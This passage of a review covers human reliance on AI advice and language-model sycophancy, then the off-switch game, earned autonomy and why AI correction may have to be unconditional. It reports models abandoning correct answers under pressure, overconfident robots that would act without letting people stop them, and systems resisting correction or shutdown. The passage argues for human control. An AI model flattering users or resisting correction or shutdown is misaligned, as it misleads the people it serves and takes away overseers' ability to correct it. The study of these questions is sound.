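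Both averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. Part of that drop may come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from the bad advice, and the trial can't separate the two because no doctors worked without recommendations. It also can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it. ChatGPT-4o is far behind the models of December 2026, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result is mainly about the doctors.

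### Rejecting better advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, came close to testing a record of disagreements as a teaching tool. In the first of their five studies, people used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done relative to their classmates. One group made 15 forecasts and after each saw their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast and the true result. Other groups saw only their own results, only the model's, or none. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for forecasting ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

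The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's results and a human's, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one study that gap could be due to chance.

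Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, even though those errors were larger than the model's.

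A record of 15 cases is also short, and the model's advantage was small relative to the errors. The model missed by an average of 23 percentiles and people by 27. The reported figures imply that 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results in the first study saw cases on which the model was, on the whole, no more accurate than the human, so their record gave them no reason to prefer the model.

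Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth), and let them revise. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. The measure was the *weight on advice*:

(final guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess).

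The measure of influence is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. It averaged 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. The algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the popularity of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive.

People can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's estimate drew on guesses by 314 people. Anyone aiming for accuracy should have dropped their own guess almost entirely, but on average people moved only about a third of the way toward the algorithm's.

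### What tips people one way or the other

Much of the difference comes from whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues showed their participants no results, and they note that people in the earlier experiments who had seen none either preferred the model or were indifferent.

Whether people choose an algorithm's estimate also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants chose it over another participant's estimate but 66% chose it over their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment.

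Expertise can make people better or worse at using advice. On a set of forecasts and estimates, seventy US national security professionals gave all advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate than laypeople's when the advice came from an algorithm. But very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their less experienced colleagues. A habit of sticking to one's own answer would produce both results, because it makes people less likely to follow any advice, good or bad.

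Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report three studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Doctors might also accept a model more readily if they could modify its answers, but a hospital would still have to check whether their changes improved those answers.

Whether people follow aids too much or too little may also depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis or controlling machinery, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. Research on aversion has mostly concerned predictions of people's future behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong.

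This pattern partly reflects what researchers looked for. When they plant wrong advice, they can find people following it too readily, but when the model is always the better choice, the only error they can find is people using it too little. The same radiologist might rely on a model too much in some cases and too little in others.

### Two rates instead of one trust score

Suppose two doctors each disagree with a model in 100 cases, and the model is right in 50 of them. Both switch to the model's answer 50 times, so they would get the same score on any measure of how much advice they accept. The first doctor switches in 45 of the 50 cases where the model is right and 5 of the 50 where it is wrong, and ends up right in 90 cases. The second switches in 25 of each and ends up right in 50. The first doctor's relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance, as defined earlier, are both 0.9,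 and the second doctor's are both 0.5. Advising the second doctor to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not help, because their problem is telling good advice from bad.

Luck complicates these measures. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, avoided this problem by having 703 people play a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers scored each guess against the more common colour in the pile, not the card drawn. In a pile that is 60% red, "red" is the better guess even though it is wrong four times in ten. A hospital's record contains only the outcomes, not how likely they were, so a single resolved case can make a sensible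 decision look like a mistake.

The researchers then calculated how often players who started with the worse guess corrected it, and how often those who started with the better guess kept it. The AI was equally well calibrated in three groups, but players in two of them saw a biased sample of the cards. In one of those two, the bias made players more confident of red in the piles where, for a given AI probability, red was less likely. These players corrected a bad first guess at least 15 percentage points less often than players in the other two groups. Good reliance therefore depends on how well the model's confidence fits with the person's, as well as on the person's attitude.

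The researchers also adjusted the AI's stated probabilities to suit data on earlier players' confidence, without teaching the players anything. With the adjusted AI, players both corrected bad guesses and kept good ones about 2 points more often, though the evidence that they corrected more bad guesses was weak.

### When the first reader is a model

In the London study the model replaced the second reader of each mammogram, but a model can also replace the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the second reader. Four radiologists reviewed images of the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with the first reader's marks on the screen. The study randomized whether those marks came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told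 which.

Their counts, which pool human and AI first readers, separate the two kinds of reliance. Each entry is one reading of one breast.

| First reader's verdict | Readings | Second reader's verdict was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Correct clearance | 998 | 943 (94%) |
| Correct detection | 316 | 303 (96%) |

The second readers seldom spoiled a correct verdict, but they put right fewer than half of the wrong ones.

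Second readers in the study appeared to defer less to the AI than to a colleague, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, after adjustment for whether the first verdict was right. Second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. They corrected 63% of its false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses. However, the AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a colleague did (85.0%).

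When the first reader was the AI, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings if they knew it was the AI and in 13.6% if they did not. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that knowing the source made the second readers more critical.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct detections of cancer, all made by the AI. They knew the mark was the AI's in seven cases and did not in six, so the label "AI" probably doesn't explain the dismissals. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and the AI's many false alarms may have made its correct marks easier to dismiss. In London, too, the flags that arbitrators dismissed turned out to be cancer more often when the model had raised them than when a person had.

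Second readers in ordinary screening may be less alert than the radiologists in this study. More than a third of the women had cancer, and the radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

### Screeners and a faulty score

A software fault created a natural experiment on when screeners at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline override a tool's risk scores. From August 2016, the tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would later be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The fault made some of the tool's inputs read as zero, so it sometimes showed the wrong score.

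De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners did up to the end of 2017. Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it should not have labelled that way. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

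These screeners responded to the tool, raising their investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. Investigating riskier cases more often would not be enough to show this, because screeners who ignored the score would also have done so. They seem to have used the score without relying on it entirely.

It probably helped that screeners had heard the call and could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A new screener who had always worked with the score might not do as well.

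The evidence on overestimated risk is weaker. Screeners investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with about 45% of all cases. Below the top range of scores, they made little adjustment when the score was too high. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the working model would have shown, which doesn't establish whether the child was safe or in danger. Screeners also had to consider resources and recent investigations, so a screener who closed a high-scoring case might still have agreed with the tool's estimate of the risk.

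### Does feedback help?

People can learn quickly when to believe a model if they find out the truth after every case. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the truth. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns:

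| Condition | The AI was usually right when its confidence was | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

In the standard condition, people accepted 72% of the AI's right answers at first and 90% by the end, while their acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. Because half the answers were right, overall acceptance fell only from about 60% to 54%, so a single trust score would not have shown most of this learning.

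Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. Let *c* be the AI's stated confidence and *v* the chance that the person gives it of being right. Then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The number *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. The change in *w* is also larger when the stated confidence is further from 50%.

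At the start, the average participant had a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69. Such a person takes a stated 90% to mean about 89%. If the AI then turns out to be wrong and the person learns at a rate of 0.2, their *b* falls to 0.42 and their *w* to 0.30, so they take the next 90% to mean about 75%. They also take a stated 10% to mean about 44%, up from 29%, because the error has taught them that the AI's confidence is a weak guide, whether high or low. Repeated feedback can then restore *w* or push it below zero.

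When the pattern was reversed, so that the model was least reliable when its confidence was highest, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. People can evidently learn to discount an overconfident model, but many struggle to learn this reversed pattern.

Differences between the tasks may explain why feedback helped here but put Dietvorst and colleagues' participants off the better model. In the dot task, people chose which answers to accept, and the clue was so informative that perfect use of it would have given 97% accuracy. In the forecasting studies, people made a single choice between two forecasters who both made large errors. Anyone who sees a model miss by 23 percentiles can tell that it is imperfect, but to tell that it is the better forecaster, they have to keep a running total of both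 forecasters' errors. A hospital that showed its staff resolved disagreements could also show them these totals, though neither experiment tested this.

Another approach is to teach people rules from a few well-chosen cases. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, did this with questions about short passages of text. Their algorithm assumes that a learner will apply the lesson of each example to similar cases. It repeatedly picks the example, and the range of cases around it, that should most improve the learner's decisions about when to rely on the AI. For each of nine examples, the learner:

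1. answers the question, then sees the correct answer and the AI's;
2. sees two contrasting cases and some typical words, which show how far the lesson extends;
3. writes a rule about what the AI is good or bad at.

The learners then took a 15-question test without feedback. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its answer. An untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding. Scores out of 100 measure how closely the wording of an answer overlaps with the correct wording.

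| Questions | Taught | Untaught, but saw the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Answered by the person | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves but not when to defer. Although the taught group couldn't see the AI's answers, it did as well overall as the group that could, which suggests that the lessons helped. But because the groups differed in both teaching and access to the AI's answers, we can't tell how much.

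Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote rules that matched the AI's real strengths and weaknesses. Those 25 scored 62.8, and the other 25 scored 53.5. More careful participants may have both written better rules and given better answers. The AI was also designed to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others, and a real model's weaknesses would be harder to put into a rule.

None of these experiments shows that the benefit lasts. The median participant in the dot task finished in about nine minutes, and Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after teaching them. Doctors may wait months for a result, see few disagreements of any one kind, and receive an updated model before they have learned how the old one behaves.

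A designer can also change the advice to suit the people who receive it. McLaughlin and Spiess had participants make 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. People who used it did better than either people or the best algorithm alone. To build such a system, a designer can look for where people go wrong without help, which requires a record of their unaided answers.

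### How reliance distorts the record

A person who sees the model's advice before answering changes what goes into the log. Suppose a doctor and a model who answered 1,000 yes-or-no cases independently would agree on 800 (760 of them correctly) and disagree on 200. The model would be right in 120 of the disagreements and the doctor in 80. The log will look very different if the doctor sees the model's answer first and the hospital stores only the doctor's final one:

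| What the doctor does with the advice | Logged disagreements | Model right | Doctor right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Adopts it in three-quarters of disagreements, whoever is right | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| Adopts it in 90% of disagreements when it is right and 50% when it is wrong | 52 | 12 (23%) | 40 (77%) |
| Distrusts it, never adopts it, and abandons 5% of the answers they would have shared | 240 | 158 (66%) | 82 (34%) |

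A doctor who relies on the model indiscriminately erases three-quarters of the evidence, and one who is averse to it adds disagreements by avoiding its answer. The third row is the most misleading. This doctor uses the advice well, raising their accuracy from 84% to about 91%, but the log makes the model look worse than the doctor because most of the cases in which it corrected them are recorded as agreements.

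The third log shows that this doctor is probably right when they disagree after seeing the advice, so the hospital has little reason to discourage such overrides. But a system like CoDoC sends cases to doctors who haven't seen the model's answer, so the independent figures apply to them. A deferral rule trained on the third log would send these doctors too many cases.

### Recording the person's answer first

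The remedy is to store the person's answer before they see the advice, then the advice, then the final answer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy people may lose by answering before they see a model's answer. In the trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Of these, 43 answered before seeing the model's answer, and 27 saw the model's answer first. The answer-first group scored 75% before the model's help and 82% after it, while the AI-first group scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care, the answer-first group scored 8.9 points lower.

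Answering first also took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six clinicians who had not followed the instructions. Answering first may also lead people to defend their initial answer. The forecasters in Ming's pilot study who used a model to check an earlier guess did badly, although nobody had assigned them to work that way.

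After the clinicians saw the model's response, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%. Comparing their first and final answers revealed this harm, which a log of final answers alone would have hidden.

The software also has to keep the person's answer out of the model's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was anchoring on the clinician's answer. A hospital can prevent this by running the model on the case alone and revealing its answer afterwards.

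It could also save time by asking doctors for an independent answer in only a random tenth of cases. With 10,000 cases and an extra 92 seconds each, answering first every time would take doctors about 256 hours, while answering first in a tenth of cases would take about 26. If doctor and model disagree in one case in ten, the smaller sample would still contain about 100 independent disagreements. By the earlier estimates, that is enough to detect a 65–35 split between them, but far too few to detect a 55–45 split.

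## Can an AI system learn when to yield to a person and when to hold its ground?

When a user says a language model's answer is wrong, the model can err by abandoning a right answer under pressure (sycophancy) or by keeping a wrong one after a sound correction (stubbornness).

### How often models make each error

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They then challenged every answer separately with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Neither challenge contains any information about the question.

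| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) | 14 (8%) | 11 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) | 30 (23%) | 11 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 93 (71%) | 11 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

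GPT-5.2 gave way mostly when its answer was doubted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly when its answer was contradicted, so a test using only doubt would have ranked them in the opposite order from a test using only contradiction. Both models generally stated higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but they still abandoned right answers when challenged.

Much stronger models have since replaced these, and developers now publish their own measurements. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy in Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The scale measures excessive praise, agreement and contrition, so a model that rejected sound corrections could still score well.

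The length of the model's reply also matters. Lee limited a small model, Qwen3-4B, to 96 tokens (pieces of words) when it answered a challenge. It repaired 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A developer who tested only short replies might train the model to resist challenges that help it when it can reply at greater length.

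### How much weight should a correction get?

If a model and an adviser make independent errors on a question with two possible answers, we can calculate how much weight to give each. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 4:1 to 12:7, or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

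Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this standard. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then showed it advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy. In one condition, they hid the first model's earlier answer from it. Gemma 3 12B then switched more often than not unless its initial confidence had been above 96%, even though the adviser's stated accuracy was only 70%. When the stated accuracy was 50%, which made the advice uninformative, the threshold was still 77%.

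Showing the model its earlier answer made it less likely to change that answer. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, when the advice disagreed with it, the model changed its answer in 39% of cases if the earlier answer was visible, compared with 85% if it was hidden. The model therefore gave too much weight both to opposing advice and to its own previous answer. In an ordinary conversation, where the earlier answer is visible, the two biases partly cancel.

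Sycophancy in conversation seems to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Before this training, models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version did so after it. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. One explanation, from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), is that training on human ratings can reward agreement over accuracy when the ratings are flawed.

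### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train against both errors at once. Their method works as follows:

1. Two small models answer a trivia question separately, so that they often disagree.
2. They argue for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, to appeal to emotion, to resist or to accept. The alternatives form a branching tree of possible conversations.
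3. Each reply gets a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. A reply that just says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to right answers later.
4. The researchers pair alternative replies that give different answers and mark the one with the higher score as preferred.
5. They discard some of the pairs that reward resistance, which are more common, until the two kinds are balanced.
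6. They train a model to imitate the preferred replies, then to make each preferred reply more probable relative to its alternative.

They tested the result on new conversations. In half of these, the model had given a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Right after a wrong correction | Right after a sound correction | Overall |
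| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of this kind | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist made it reject most sound corrections, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all. On a separate test, asking "Are you sure?" reduced the original model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. After balanced training, the model's accuracy stayed at 73% when it was asked the same question.

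The researchers could also predict with 96% accuracy whether a smaller model trained this way would switch answers, based on the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had in effect learned to choose the answer it found more plausible, which works well for trivia but would work badly when a sound correction rests on private information and so looks implausible to the model.

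The best policy also depends on how often the corrections are right. In this test, half were. If 90% were right and the model responded to right and wrong corrections as before, it would end up right in about 70% of cases, while a model that always yielded would be right in 90%. To decide how readily to yield, a model needs to know the share of corrections that are right, which a disagreement record can provide for each type of case and each group of people.

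### Later attempts to balance the two

Later studies confirm that training models only against sycophancy can make them resist valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models that had learned only to resist users accepted 27–47% of valid corrections. A method that rewarded better reasoning raised the rate to 65–80%.

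Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately how models respond to pressure and to evidence. When the model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when it saw the note. It corrected only 53.9% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning "I think", even though it often gave way to users who offered no evidence.

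The researchers then trained four small models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. On one set of questions, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced its yielding by 33 points but also its acceptance of evidence by about 50. Joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The results were worst for Qwen3-8B, which had seldom yielded to pressure before training.

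One reason may be that the same parts of a network drive both behaviours, as Ma and colleagues found. Lee saw a similar connection when altering the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. An adjustment that stopped the model from abandoning right answers also reduced its repairs of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying such adjustments selectively could have raised accuracy by 6.9 points if Lee had known exactly which first answers were right, but the gain was at most 0.4 points with the best available prediction.

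In these training studies, the corrections came from other models, scripted messages or reference texts. A disagreement record would contain corrections that doctors or caseworkers made in their work, and none of the studies shows whether a model can learn from those.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

A model doesn't have to judge every correction if it can identify the cases where people are more likely to be right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences making factual claims, all from the company's Gemini chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The ground truth was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters who had already judged every sentence.

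The AI rater searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. For the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority vote of ordinary human raters instead.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy, all 1,918 | Accuracy, the 280 doubtful ones |
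| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People given AI help on every sentence did better than without it but did not beat the AI. Sending people only the doubtful sentences, much as CoDoC does with mammograms, worked better than either people or the AI alone.

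The effect of the AI's help also depended on what raters saw. Seeing only its search results and selected quotations improved their judgment when the AI's verdict was right and did not significantly harm their judgment when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues point out that they had no separate set of sentences for choosing the 62% threshold, so they picked a value that worked well on the sentences they were scoring. The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% is therefore probably somewhat too high. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Practice may explain part of the further rise to 91.3%, because many of the people who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds.

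By a later round, practice had clearly raised the accuracy of individual raters working without help, from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The AI's evidence no longer helped them with the doubtful sentences, and seeing its full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. A deferral rule and the help that goes with it can therefore become outdated when the people change, even if the model doesn't.

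High accuracy from a person and a model working together doesn't prove that the person is supervising the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

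Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and leaves the rest to a model that is right 70% of the time. Together they get 82 right, more than either would alone, but nobody has checked any of the model's 60 answers. If the model improves to 99%, the person adds almost nothing and still can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

### When does an uncertain system gain by obeying?

Whether to let people stop a system is a question of authority, but researchers have also studied when it would benefit the system. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot built to do what is best for a person without knowing for certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

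Let *U* be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off, and let π(*U*) be the chance that the person allows an action of that value. The robot's gain from waiting is

E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. The first term is the value of letting the person decide, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

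Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the person makes the wrong decision equally often in both cases.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, person never errs | Value of waiting, person errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% of the time |
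| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 4% of the time |

A more certain robot tolerates less human error. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a long record of success would also make a robot more certain, and so less likely to let a competent adult stop it.

This is dangerous if the robot is overconfident. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is good at 98% when the true figure is 80%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot acts at once and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have given 6.8. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an extremely uncertain robot would defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

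In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of orders. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's own decisions. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by acting on the preferences it has inferred. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. The eventual gain is larger for people who make more mistakes, but it comes more slowly because their orders reveal less about what they want.

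These results depend on the robot considering everything the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only time and energy, and a person orders it to take a slower route that uses more energy, so that it avoids a playground. If the robot assumes that people prefer to save time and energy, it will treat the order as a mistake, however often the person repeats it. Milli and colleagues found that a robot that leaves out something relevant obeys less than it should, while one that also considers irrelevant things obeys more. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should favour obedience in the meantime.

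### Should a good record earn more freedom?

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving AI systems more autonomy as they prove themselves, as organisations already do with people. A system earns autonomy separately for each skill. It first observes, then writes practice drafts, then proposes work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

The system can move up to a stage beyond practice drafts only if it needs fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier and the share of its work that needs correction is below a set limit. If a reliable quality score exists, enough of its work must also pass on that score. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or it faces unfamiliar cases. The proposal's small pilot used one model to judge the quality of another's answers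 and did not test whether these promotion rules work.

A low correction rate can mean that the system has become competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Corrections also measure disagreement with the reviewer, regardless of who was right. A system that copied a doctor's mistakes could be promoted, while one that was right to disagree would be held back. Resolved disagreements would be a better basis for promotion, because a correction would count against the system only if the correction was sound. The first promotion rule also needs to change. Read literally, it would block a system that had needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate could never fall.

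A system with a perfect record can still make serious errors. After 1,000 cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 30 errors a day at 10,000 decisions a day. This calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but a system with more freedom will probably meet new kinds of cases.

### Why correction may have to be unconditional

A record of past disagreements can help people decide how much freedom to give a system, but it is a much weaker reason for the system to resist when they take that freedom back. People most need to correct a system when its values or its picture of the world are wrong, and its estimate of who is right is then likely to be wrong too. A rule such as "accept correction unless you are confident that you are right" therefore fails when correction matters most, as it did for the overconfident robot above. People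 would also find it hard to tell whether the system's resistance was justified.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on similar reasoning. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without being aware of it, and people can't yet verify a model's values well enough to rule this out. The constitution allows Claude to object openly and decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but asks it not to use deception or sabotage against legitimate oversight, and not to resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, so a good record can still matter, but people decide how much autonomy to grant because of it.

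Microsoft takes a similar position in a draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

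The main objection is that people also make mistakes, so a system that always accepts corrections will accept some that are wrong. In the example with the 80% estimate, a person who errs 10% of the time reduces the value of waiting from 8 to 6.8. Accepting that loss lets people stop a system whose confidence is misplaced, but the loss grows as systems become more reliable relative to the people who oversee them.

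The toddler in the car is a less serious objection than it seems. A car can ignore a toddler's command because the toddler has no authority over it, even if the toddler happens to be right. The car's owner has that authority, even if the owner drives worse than the car. A system can therefore decide whether to accept a correction based on who gives it, without considering who has the better record.

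### Stating dissent without disobeying

One compromise is to let the record determine how strongly a system warns of a possible mistake, but not whether it complies. If a radiologist dismisses a model's flag, the system could show that cancer later appeared in one in 26 such cases, the rate among the London women whose flags the readers overruled, and then leave the decision to the radiologist. If the rate for a certain kind of flag were one in three, the system would display the warning more prominently.

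This would let people benefit from a system's knowledge without giving it control. It also separates what a model says from what it does. A model ordered to stop should stop, but it shouldn't say that stopping was the better choice if its evidence suggests otherwise, since that would be sycophancy.

Training a model to defend right answers may also make it less willing to follow instructions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that their method, which concerns only factual beliefs, could make models harder to control, but they did not test whether it affected instruction-following. A developer who wants a model to hold its ground on facts and still follow instructions would have to test for this separately.

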